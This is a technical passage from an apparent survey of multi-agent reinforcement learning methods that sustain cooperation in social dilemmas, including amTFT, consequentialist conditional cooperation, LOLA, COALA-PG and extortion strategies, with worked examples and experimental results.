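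Researchers therefore describe whole policies, rather than single actions, as cooperative or defecting. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) defines a *sequential social dilemma* as a Markov game with separate sets of cooperative and defecting policies, whose payoffs form a social dilemma in at least some states. But an agent can't see its partner's policy. It sees at most the partner's actions and their effects, and has to decide from those whether to punish.

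The usual test is Coins, the Coin Game that Stastny and colleagues also used. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear at random. An agent gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Suppose the agents pick up one coin per step, its colour is random, and each has an even chance of getting it when both want it. If both take only their own colour, each earns 0.5 a step. If both take everything, each earns 0. An agent that takes everything from a partner that doesn't earns 0.75, and the partner loses 0.25. Coins is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma on average, as Altmann and colleagues point out. (They give 1.5 and −0.5 for the last case, which is twice what these assumptions imply, but the order of the payoffs is the same.)

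In the game Coins, a step to the left may lead towards the agent's own coin, its partner's coin or both, so no single move is a defection. Researchers still use the game. *VS-Bench* (2025) includes it in a test of models that work from images, and language models write programs to play it in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

### Adding up what the partner gained

Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich proposed *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT) in 2017 and revised it in 2018. Stastny and colleagues later adapted it for their experiments on fairness. An amTFT agent doesn't ask whether its partner took the right action. It estimates how much the partner gained by taking a different one. If A uses amTFT against B, it works as follows:

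1. Before meeting B, A trains two policies in a simulator by *self-play*, which means training an agent against copies of itself. The cooperative policy maximises the sum of both agents' payoffs. In training the selfish policy, each copy maximises only its own.
2. A starts by cooperating. After each step, it compares B's action with the one the cooperative policy would have taken in B's place. It simulates what would follow from each, and estimates how much B gained by the difference.
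3. A adds this gain to a running total, B's *debit*.
4. When the debit passes a threshold θ, A plays the selfish policy for just long enough to cost B as much as the debit.
5. A resets the debit to zero and returns to cooperation.

Let *Q*(*s*, *b*) be the total discounted payoff that B can expect if it takes action *b* in state *s* while A cooperates, and both follow the cooperative policy from the next step on. If B takes action *b*ₜ where the cooperative policy would have taken *c*ₜ, its gain *d*ₜ and its debit *D*ₜ are

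*d*ₜ = *Q*(*s*ₜ, *b*ₜ) − *Q*(*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ) and *D*ₜ = *D*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ.

Let *s*′ be the next state. Let *V*(*s*′) be B's expected total from there if both agents cooperate, and *V*ₖ(*s*′) be B's expected total if both play selfishly for *k* steps and then cooperate. A sets the length of the punishment to the smallest *k* for which δ(*V*(*s*′) − *V*ₖ(*s*′)) is at least *D*ₜ.

In the simplified version of Coins, suppose θ = 2 and δ = 0.99. Each time B takes one of A's coins, it gains 1 but loses 0.2 because of the detour, so the debit rises by 0.8. The third theft brings the debit to 2.4, above the threshold. While both agents take every coin, B earns 0 a step instead of 0.5. B would lose 1.95 over four such steps and 2.43 over five, so A plays selfishly for five steps.

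If A's estimates are exact and it punishes any gain at all (θ = 0), then B's best reply is to cooperate throughout, provided that two conditions hold. During a punishment, B must not be able to do better than by playing its own selfish policy, because A worked out the cost on that assumption. And in every state, for every action *b* that B could take instead of the cooperative action *c*,

*Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *c*) < δ E[*V*(*s*′) − *V*∞(*s*′)],

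where E is the average over the states *s*′ that *b* can lead to, and *V*∞ is B's total if both play selfishly for ever. This is the deterrence condition from the section on punishment, applied to each state separately. If permanent punishment would cost B more than it gained, some finite punishment is also long enough, and A can look for the shortest.

With a positive θ, B can keep some gains, but no more than about θ over the whole game, because the debit doesn't fade with time. The designer accepts this loss because the estimates contain errors, which also add up. If each step's estimate is off by about 0.1 in either direction, the errors will typically add up to about 3 after 1,000 steps, so even an honest partner will eventually pass a threshold of 2. Raising θ makes these mistaken punishments rarer but lets a cheat keep more. Each punishment is short, so, as the earlier arithmetic showed,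 a mistaken one does little harm.

A debit also protects only against partners that cheat for gain. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents, includes a Coins partner that sometimes spitefully goes after the other agent's coins even though it hurts itself by doing so. If B loses more by making a detour to A's coin than the 1 it gets for taking it, *d*ₜ is negative, and amTFT records no offence although A has lost 2.

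### What happened in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich measured what each policy earned against a copy of itself, and how much better its partner did by cooperating with it than by defecting. They found the following in Coins:

| Policy | Payoff against itself | Partner's gain from cooperating rather than defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −41 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | 33 |

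Pure cooperators scored the most together, at 68 points, but a partner could score 41 points more by defecting against one than by cooperating. amTFT scored 5 points less than the pure cooperators, probably because it sometimes punished by mistake, but its partner scored 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting.

Grim trigger did worst because it treats harmless differences in action as defection. Two cooperative networks from separate training runs don't always make the same moves. To reach a coin up and to the left, one may go up first and the other left. Grim trigger compares its partner's moves with those its own cooperative network would have made, so a different route to the same coin ends cooperation for ever. If two networks agreed on 99 per cent of moves, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 moves without a mismatch. After a mismatch, grim trigger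 keeps defecting and a partner that still cooperates gets no cooperation in return, which is why partners did 59 better by defecting. amTFT registers the same mismatch, but its debit hardly changes because both routes are worth about the same to the partner.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's other game, the Pong Player's Dilemma, is the video game Pong with different rewards. An agent that scores a point gets 1 and its opponent loses 2, so the agents do best together if neither ever scores. Agents trained selfishly tried to win every point, while agents trained on the summed reward hit the ball gently back and forth. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) reused 18 pairs of these agents in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*. Two cooperators lost nothing, two selfish agents lost 5.9 each, and two amTFT agents lost 1.6 each. A partner did 2.6 better by cooperating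 with amTFT than by defecting on it.

These partners had fixed policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new, selfish learner against an amTFT agent in Coins, and it learned to cooperate, but they couldn't repeat this in Pong. The Pong figures show that a partner could gain by cooperating, but a learner has to discover that by trial and error, and the punishment comes some time after the defection.

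Defection is also fairly easy to recognise in both games, since counting stolen coins or points scored could be enough. Some partners in *Melting Pot 2.0* count coins of the wrong colour, as does one agent in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019). amTFT worked without anyone specifying what to count, but it had to observe everything its partner did.

### Watching only one's own rewards

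An agent often can't see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer's *consequentialist conditional cooperation* (CCC) therefore uses nothing but the agent's own payoffs. The agent keeps track of its average payoff per step so far. It plays the cooperative policy while the average is above a threshold *T*, and the selfish policy otherwise. The threshold is

*T* = (1 − α)*r*_CC + α*r*_CD,

where *r*_CC is the agent's long-run average when both cooperate, *r*_CD is its average when it cooperates and its partner is selfish, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. In the standard example *r*_CC is 2 and *r*_CD is 0, so α = 0.2 gives a threshold of 1.6.

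Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if the partner cooperates, both agents' average payoffs approach the payoff from mutual cooperation in the long run. They also prove that if the partner follows a policy that would leave the CCC agent's average payoff below *T*, the partner earns no more in the long run than it would from mutual defection.

The proof requires the game to be *ergodic* in its rewards, meaning that long-run averages don't depend on where the game started or on early luck. The selfish policies must form a Nash equilibrium, and any cooperative policy of one agent must work with any cooperative policy of the other. An agent that switches between its two policies must also do no worse against a cooperator than one that always cooperates. This last condition can fail when, for example, cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right,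 because an agent that keeps switching gets stuck in the middle. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest using a lower threshold to start defecting than to stop, so that the agent switches less often.

During play, a CCC agent doesn't need to see its partner's actions or the full state, and it doesn't need *Q*, which is hard to learn and takes a lot of computation to simulate. The designer can work out the thresholds in advance, but still needs a simulator, and training the cooperative policy still requires both agents' rewards.

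Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. An agent that catches a young fish gains 1 but deprives its partner of a mature fish worth 3. amTFT can't compute a debit here because the agent doesn't see its partner's catches.

The long-run threshold isn't enough for a game of limited length, because bad luck may leave two cooperators below it. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore simulated many games between cooperators and found, for each step, the total payoff that a tenth of the games fell below. They then set the threshold 5 per cent of the way from that total to what a cooperator earns against a defector. With these thresholds, CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

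### When luck misleads the agent

In Pong, CCC did about as well as amTFT with much less computation. Peysakhovich and Lerer then made the game riskier. An agent that concedes a point loses 20 with probability 0.1 instead of losing 2 for certain, which leaves the average loss unchanged.

| Policy | Pong: payoff against itself | Pong: partner's gain from cooperating | Risky Pong: payoff against itself | Risky Pong: partner's gain from cooperating |
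|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −12.8 |
| Always selfish | −5.9 | −18.4 | −5.8 | −22.6 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | 2.6 | −3.6 | 2.5 |
| CCC | 0 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −5.7 |

In risky Pong, a partner gained 5.7 more by defecting against CCC than by cooperating with it. After a defector scores ten points, there is still a 35 per cent chance that its opponent has lost nothing, and until the opponent loses something, a CCC agent has no evidence of defection. The games lasted 1,000 steps, which was too short for the random losses to average out. amTFT counts the partner's expected gain when the partner acts, so cooperating was still the partner's better choice. But amTFT lost 3.6 when it played against itself, closer to the result for two selfish agents than for two cooperators. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that amTFT needs many more simulations per decision when the payoffs are this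 random, and errors in those simulations may explain the loss.

Bad luck can also make an honest partner look like a cheat. In an example from Peysakhovich and Lerer, one player divides some money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually gives an unfair split. If the player chooses the fairer die and it comes up unfair, CCC counts this as defection, while a method based on intentions would use the player's choice of die. People playing this game also judge the player largely by the result.

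A player who defects rarely enough can exploit CCC without relying on luck. In the standard example with a threshold of 1.6, suppose B defects one week in six. A's average is then 1.67, so A never responds, and B averages 2.17 instead of 2 for as long as the game lasts. Under amTFT, each defection would add 1 to B's debit, and A would respond once the total grew too large.

Because CCC averages over the whole past, it also reacts slowly late in a game, both to defection and to renewed cooperation. After 1,000 weeks of cooperation, B could defect for 250 weeks before A's average fell to 1.6. If both then defected for 100 weeks and B went back to cooperating, A would keep defecting for another 43 weeks before its average was above the threshold again. A partner can speed up the return to cooperation by giving the CCC agent extra payoff, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

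They conclude that agents will need to judge a partner by both intentions and outcomes. Neither method guarantees protection against a partner that wants to do damage for its own sake.

### Accidents and randomised agreements

An agent's actions don't reliably show its intentions if they can misfire. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) gives a rule for how many defections an agent should forgive. The agent compares two explanations: its partner means to cooperate but does the opposite with probability ε, or it means to defect and misfires equally often. It forgives *k* defections in *h* rounds if the first explanation is more likely. If the agent initially considers both equally likely, it forgives whenever *k* is less than *h*/2, for any ε below one half. The rule works if partners are of these two types. It would indefinitely forgive a partner that deliberately defects in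 a third of the rounds, because the agent doesn't consider that possibility.

Some agreements require the agents to randomise, so no single action can break them. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) have each agent test statistically whether the others' actions fit the agreed probabilities, and punish permanently once there is enough evidence that they don't.

For example, suppose B has agreed to cooperate in a random 80 per cent of rounds, and A suspects that B cooperates in only 60 per cent. A starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 each time B cooperates and by 0.4/0.2 = 2 each time B defects. If B is honest, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If B cooperates in only 60 per cent of rounds, the score reaches 20 after about 30 rounds on average. A test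 like this avoids the problem with amTFT's debit, which errors will eventually push past any fixed threshold.

Capitaine and colleagues propose two versions of their test. The first limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole game, but it handles only partners that deviate in the same way every round, and it gives a Nash equilibrium that may not be subgame perfect. The second tests the rounds in separate blocks. It handles any kind of deviation and gives a subgame perfect equilibrium, up to events of small probability, but it does not limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole game. Both versions punish for ever, so one false alarm ends cooperation. The method allows any number of players, with stricter tests as the number grows, but it applies to repeated stage games and not to games like Coins, where the state changes.

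### Doing without the partner's rewards

amTFT and CCC both assume that the designer can train in the game beforehand, using the partner's rewards as well as the agent's own. That is reasonable for a published game, but a firm won't usually know what the other firm's jobs are worth. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, remove this requirement for some games.

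The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions. It then estimates what it would earn if the two swapped places, and uses this as a stand-in for the partner's payoff. It trains two policies: one maximises its own payoff plus a multiple of this estimate, and the other maximises its own payoff minus a multiple of it, which makes the second policy hostile to the partner as well as selfish.

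To decide between its cooperative and hostile policies, the agent compares the value it got from the partner's last action with the value it would expect if the partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy. It adds the shortfalls to a running total that can't go below zero, so a partner can't build up credit for later cheating by behaving well. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then starts again. Unlike amTFT, this method doesn't adjust the length of the punishment to what the partner gained. The designer has to tune the length until it deters cheating, and has no guarantee like amTFT's.

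Morri and colleagues tested the agent against a partner that learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation, an agent that only cooperated earned 0.7, while the PPO learner exploited it and earned 3.7. When the agent could switch policies, the two together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO learners. This worked even when the agent learned both policies during play rather than beforehand.

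In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gains an extra 2 and the other loses 2. The pair earned 16.8 out of 20 when the agent learned during play and 19.3 when it was pre-trained, compared with 14 for two PPO learners. These results go further than the original test with a learning partner, but they come from games where each action almost directly indicates cooperation or defection.

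The results in a richer game, CleanUp-Lite, are less clear. Two agents live on a grid with an orchard and a river. Apples earn 1 each but grow only if somebody cleans the river, and cleaning earns nothing. Either agent can disable the other for five rounds. Two PPO learners earned 14 in total. A PPO learner earned 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the one that only cooperated. With five runs per setting and margins of up to 5 points, these totals are too uncertain to rank the three pairings. The PPO learner cleaned more when its partner could punish it, but Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is dividing the work.

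Swapping places also works only if the agents face similar choices. Morri and colleagues' method worked with unequal payoffs as long as both agents ranked the outcomes in the same order. It would fail in the earlier example, where A's slot is worth 1 to A and B's job is worth 10 to B, because A could not learn from its own experience how much the job is worth to B.

### More partners and other ways to judge them

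All of these methods except *Test-then-Punish* are built for two agents. In a larger group, an agent may be unable to help the agent that helped it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies four agents arranged so that each can help the next one but not the one before, so ordinary tit-for-tat fails.

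Le Gléau and colleagues extend amTFT with a graph of who is helping whom. To judge whether one agent is helping another, their agents compare the value of the first agent's action under a policy trained to help the second with its value under a selfish policy. This did better than selfish play, though Le Gléau and colleagues say that it struggles to detect the graph accurately. The training required also grows quickly with the number of agents, because each agent trains a policy for every combination of agents it might help. That is 16 policies for four agents and 1,024 for ten.

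If partners change all the time, no agent meets the same partner often enough to build up a debit. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), randomly paired agents play Coins and share their assessments of one another with their neighbours.

The designers must still agree on a cooperative policy. Otherwise amTFT may punish a partner for following a different cooperative policy, as it did in Stastny and colleagues' experiments.

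Other researchers have the agents learn how to respond instead of giving them a formula. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), an agent receives a reward for reciprocating its partner's influence on its own payoffs. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) trains a network to flag the actions that harm the agent most. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) train agents against many different partners, and the agents learn to adjust to each new one during play without a separate detector.

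## Training agents that learn to reciprocate

In most of the methods so far, a designer writes the rule for reciprocating, as in amTFT. But agents might also learn from their own payoffs to reciprocate, and many will keep learning after deployment. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually leads such agents to defect on each other, unless they account for their partner's learning.

### Why separate learners end up defecting

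In the standard example, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. A *naive learner* treats its partner as a fixed part of the world and changes its policy to raise its own payoff. In a single-round game, it therefore cooperates less after every update until it stops cooperating.

Repeating the game helps only if the partner already reciprocates. If B's probability of cooperating is *r* higher after A cooperates than after A defects, then each time A cooperates, it loses 1 in that round and gains an average of 2*r* in the next. In a very long game where only the average payoff matters, cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if *r* is more than 1/2. Untrained policies hardly respond to the partner, so both learners cut back on cooperation. Once both have stopped, neither gains by starting again alone.

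A naive learner's update does include B's reactions under B's present policy, but it leaves out B's learning. If A rewarded cooperation and punished defection for long enough, B's own updates would lead it to cooperate, and A would benefit. (Separate learners do sometimes end up cooperating, as with the Q-learners that keep prices high in a later section.)

### Taking the partner's next update into account

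*Learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, adds the missing effect. Let θ_A and θ_B be the parameters of the two policies, and V_A and V_B the agents' payoffs. A naive learner moves θ_A in the direction that raises V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA agent first predicts that B will take a naive step of size α, and then moves θ_A in the direction that raises its payoff after that step:

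θ_A ← θ_A + η d/dθ_A V_A(θ_A, θ_B + α ∂V_B/∂θ_B).

Here η is the size of A's own step. B's predicted step depends on θ_A, so the derivative includes the effect of A's policy on what B learns. LOLA-DiCE, an improved version that can also look several steps ahead, uses this form.

As an example of one step, suppose A cooperates with probability *x* after B cooperates and *y* after B defects. B cooperates with probability *q* regardless of the past. B's payoff then changes by 2(*x* − *y*) − 1 for each unit increase in *q*. Suppose all three probabilities start at 0.5, with α = 0.2 and η = 0.1.

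- If A learns naively, its payoff has a slope of −0.5 in both *x* and *y*, so both fall to 0.45.
- If A uses LOLA, it predicts that B will lower *q* to 0.3. Raising *x* would then cost A 0.3 per unit, but it would also make B's next step more cooperative, which is worth 0.8. The total slope is +0.5. For *y* the direct cost is 0.7 and the effect on B costs another 0.8, so the slope is −1.5. A moves to *x* = 0.55 and *y* = 0.35.

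| | A cooperates after B cooperates (*x*) | A cooperates after B defects (*y*) | B cooperates (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one naive step | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| After one LOLA step | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| After three naive steps | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0 |
| After three LOLA steps | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

After three LOLA steps, *x* − *y* is above 1/2 and B starts learning to cooperate. A's strategy is now close to tit-for-tat, although A optimizes only its own payoff.

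LOLA has serious practical limits. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that it assumes knowledge of the partner's learning rule, considers only the immediate effect on the partner's updates, and needs second derivatives, which are very noisy when an agent estimates them from play. One variant estimates the partner's policy from the partner's actions but still needs both agents' payoffs. When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly predicts that the other will learn naively.

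Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) treats a whole series of games as one long task. The agent learns by trial and error how its choices in one game affect the way its partner plays in the next, so it doesn't need a model of how the partner learns.

### Watching a partner learn

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, also use a series of games, but with a single policy that has a long memory. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, a series consists of 20 episodes of 10 rounds. A naive partner sees only the current episode and updates its policy between episodes. The *learning-aware* agent sees the whole history of the series, up to 200 rounds, so it can observe how the partner's behaviour changes from one episode to the next. It has no access to the partner's parameters, policy or learning rule. Its own parameters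 stay fixed until the series ends, so within a series it can adjust only by responding to what it remembers.

Reinforcement learners need many games for each update, so a naive partner plays *B* copies of each episode in parallel and learns from all of them together. This complicates the learning-aware agent's task, because an action in one copy affects the partner's next update, and the update then affects every copy. Meulemans and colleagues derive the correct gradient for this case and call the method COALA-PG. For each action, it multiplies the direction that would make the action more likely by

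*C*/*B* + *F*,

and adds up the results over all steps and copies. *C* is the agent's reward in the rest of the current episode in that copy. *F* is its total reward in all later episodes, averaged over the copies. The agent estimates this from games it has played, using only derivatives of its own policy, and the estimate is right on average.

Dividing by *B* can determine whether A learns to cooperate. Suppose *B* = 16, and A cooperates in one copy where it would otherwise defect, which lowers its reward in that copy by 1. If A did the same in all 16 copies, B's update would raise A's later reward by 3 per copy, so doing it in one copy raises the later reward by about 3/16 per copy. In COALA-PG, the immediate loss counts as 1/16 and the later gain as 3/16, so A learns to cooperate. The M-FOS gradient doesn't scale down the current episode, so the loss counts as 1 against the same gain of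 3/16, and A learns to defect. A method that ignores the other copies has the same flaw.

Meulemans and colleagues trained agents against naive learners only. The M-FOS agents defected from the start of each series. The COALA-PG agents first got their partners to defect less, then took advantage of their cooperation towards the end, and earned considerably more than the M-FOS agents. M-FOS had produced cooperation in its original experiments, but those used small tables of probabilities and exact payoffs, which avoid the problem of estimating from batches.

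### Extortion

An agent that can steer a partner's learning has no reason to steer it towards an equal split. Suppose A never cooperates after B defects, and cooperates with probability *x* after B cooperates. If B cooperates in a fraction *c* of the rounds of a very long game, A cooperates in a fraction *xc*. Compared with mutual defection, A gains 2*c* − *xc* and B gains 2*xc* − *c*. The two payoffs therefore satisfy

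V_A − 1 = χ(V_B − 1), where χ = (2 − *x*)/(2*x* − 1),

whatever policy B uses and however much it remembers. For *x* = 1 this is tit-for-tat, with χ = 1 and equal payoffs. For *x* = 5/7, χ is 3, so A gains three times as much as B.

| How often B cooperates | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 1.64 | 1.21 |
| Always | 2.29 | 1.43 |

B does best by always cooperating, but A keeps three quarters of the gain. This is *extortion*. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player can impose such a linear relation between the payoffs, using what they called *zero-determinant strategies*. The example belongs to a larger family that depends on both agents' last actions. In the standard example, a member of this family cooperates with the following probabilities, where φ can be any positive number up to 1/(1 + 2χ):

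| Last round | Probability that A cooperates | With χ = 3 and φ = 1/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − φ(χ − 1) | 5/7 |
| Only A cooperated | 1 − φ(1 + 2χ) | 0 |
| Only B cooperated | φ(χ + 2) | 5/7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Extortion works on a partner that keeps adjusting to A, but less well on one that refuses. If B defected forever, B would lose 0.43 a round and A would lose 1.29, so A has more to lose from a breakdown. Extortion and unconditional cooperation are also not an equilibrium of the repeated game, because if B were certain to cooperate whatever happened, A would do even better by always defecting.

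Meulemans and colleagues found that learning produces strategies close to these. They took agents that remember only the last round, trained them to earn as much as possible from naive learners, and then looked for the values of χ and φ that best matched each trained policy. The match was good for the trained policies and poor for random ones. An exact match was unlikely because Press and Dyson's strategies concern the long-run average payoff, whereas the agents' training also counted what they earned while the partner was still learning. The agents learned to extort even when they started from unconditional defection.

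### What happens when two extortionists meet

If both agents try to enforce a χ of 3, each must gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything. They end up defecting and get 1 each. But each has a partner that rewards cooperation. When A cooperates, it loses 1 and gets back 2 × 5/7 on average from B's response, for a net gain of 3/7. The same is true for B, so ordinary updates make both agents cooperate more. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, pairs of agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative once they trained against each other.

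This also explains why LOLA can lead to cooperation. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. If the agent looks only a few updates ahead, the imagined learner is still close to the real partner, which is itself an extortionist, so the agent learns both to shape its partner and to give in to it. With 20 look-ahead steps, the imagined learner has moved too far from the real partner, and the agent is left with only the incentive to extort. Meulemans and colleagues found that two such agents earned little, and that each one's policy would extort a new naive learner. Adding an ordinary update against the real partner restored cooperation.

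### Why a mixed group cooperates

A designer can put two kinds of pressure on learning-aware agents by training them in a group that also contains naive learners. Playing against naive learners teaches an agent to make its cooperation conditional, since that is how it gets them to cooperate. Playing against other learning-aware agents teaches it not to demand too much. Without naive learners in the group, Meulemans and colleagues' agents couldn't get out of mutual defection. No agent could see another learn during a series of games, so none found out that rewarding cooperation changes a partner's behaviour.

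Mutual defection isn't an equilibrium in the mixed group, because an agent that always defects can earn more reward by occasionally cooperating after rounds in which only its partner cooperated. This teaches naive learners to cooperate, and it doesn't change the agent's reward against other unconditional defectors, since such rounds never occur with them. When Meulemans and colleagues started agents very close to unconditional defection, the agents quickly learned to shape the naive learners and, after a while, to cooperate with each other.

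Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium there either, because other policies shape naive learners faster. The policies that replaced it still cooperated fully with one another.

These results used exact payoffs, but Meulemans and colleagues trained four learning-aware agents on sampled games, using COALA-PG. Each agent met a naive learner three times out of four and had to work out from its partner's behaviour which kind of partner it had. The learning-aware agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. Groups trained with the M-FOS gradient, or with a gradient that ignored the parallel copies, ended up defecting.

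The same method worked in CleanUp-lite, the game from the last section with an orchard, a polluted river and a way to disable the other agent. COALA-PG agents shaped naive partners to attack less and do more of the cleaning. This was exploitation, but the naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. Pairs of COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less than the other pairs did. This is better evidence than the Prisoner's Dilemma results, because cooperating in CleanUp-lite takes a sequence of actions.

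This method depends on the agent having somebody to exploit. The training that makes it cooperate with its equals also makes it extort weaker learners, and Meulemans and colleagues don't offer a way to get the cooperation without the extortion.

### Inferring the partner during play

Naive learners may not be necessary in the training group. An agent with a good enough memory can adapt to its partner within one game without changing its parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. Weis and colleagues found that this can replace the naive learners' parameter updates.

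Weis and colleagues had agents play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed policy, which set the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other both when they used A2C, a standard learning algorithm, and when they used the researchers' own algorithm. In the latter, the agent learns to predict the whole course of a game and uses the predictions to choose actions that lead to higher rewards.

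Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed policies. It learned to identify its partner and switch to the best reply within a game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because a partner that quickly adjusts to whatever it faces is easy to steer.
3. They trained two of these extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and their parameter updates then made the change permanent.

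In the full experiment, each agent plays both roles. It adapts quickly within a game, and over many games it slowly learns how to take advantage of partners that adapt.

Two further tests support this explanation. The agents ended up defecting when they were told at the start of each game who their partner was and so didn't need to infer it from play. They also defected when there were no fixed policies to train against. If an agent doesn't have to adapt during the game, its partner can't shape how it adapts.

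The result is less reliable for A2C than for the predictive method. With some random seeds, pairs of A2C agents began to cooperate in the third step but later went back to defecting, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Every game also lasted exactly 100 rounds. Perfect reasoners would defect in the last round, and therefore in every round before it. The method relies on the networks being too small to reason this way, but larger models might be able to. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale because language models already learn in context. A later section covers fine-tuned language models.

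### Other successors to LOLA

Juan Duque and colleagues' *Advantage Alignment* (2025) builds reciprocity directly into the update. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent expected. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the rule, which for two agents replaces A's advantage *a* with

*a* + βδ*hb*,

where *b* is the advantage of the same joint action for B, *h* is the discounted sum of A's earlier advantages, and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose βδ = 0.5 and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for A and 2 for B. If things have gone well for A lately and *h* is 2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, so A learns to cooperate in such situations. If *h* is −2, it is −3, and A learns to defect. The rule also works with more than two agents and with continuous actions, but A has to estimate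 B's advantages.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a network, DUOS, to find the update rule. After each match of 20 rounds, DUOS takes what the agent saw and earned and outputs changes to the agent's probabilities of cooperating. They trained it to maximise the agent's payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches. In 40 per cent of lifetimes the agent played copies of itself, in another 40 per cent it played naive learners, and in the rest it played partners that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Later rounds of training added opponents built to exploit DUOS. Once deployed, the only information DUOS needs about its partner is the actions it sees.

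In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a naive learner facing DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4 per cent. At those rates the naive learner can't have earned more than about 0.63 a round, though it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. This is worse for the partner than Press and Dyson's extortion, under which cooperating leaves the partner better off. DUOS got this result by changing its policy as the partner learned. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds.

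DUOS reached mutual cooperation with a copy of itself in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds, and copies from different training runs behaved similarly. Self-interest doesn't fully explain this, because when DUOS trained against a copy, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of their payoffs. Raising its partner's payoff therefore counted as much as raising its own.

Lee and colleagues also held a tournament, in which DUOS had the highest average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. In Chicken it did worse against the two other methods that had trained only to exploit naive learners, because neither side gave way and they mostly crashed. In the Coin Game the rule it discovered was almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, so it didn't shape its partners.

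The tournament is weak evidence about some of the rival methods. Lee and colleagues left out Advantage Alignment because they couldn't reproduce its published results. COALA-PG came last in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Lee and colleagues used their own reimplementation and trained it only to shape others, without the mixed group that Meulemans and colleagues found essential.

### Forcing equal payoffs

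An agent that can extort its partner can also use that power to enforce fairness. If it imposes χ = 1, it gives up the larger share, but its partner can then raise its own payoff only by raising the agent's too. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag et al., 2025) extends this from repeated games to Markov games and shows how such an agent, called an *enforcer*, can learn to do it.

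In the standard example, whenever B defects and A cooperates, B gets 3 more than A. If A plays tit-for-tat, it defects in the next round and gets the difference back if B cooperates. More generally, an enforcer acts so that each round corrects the imbalance its partner caused in the previous round. In a game that may end at any time, the last imbalance can go uncorrected, so payoffs under tit-for-tat are only approximately equal.

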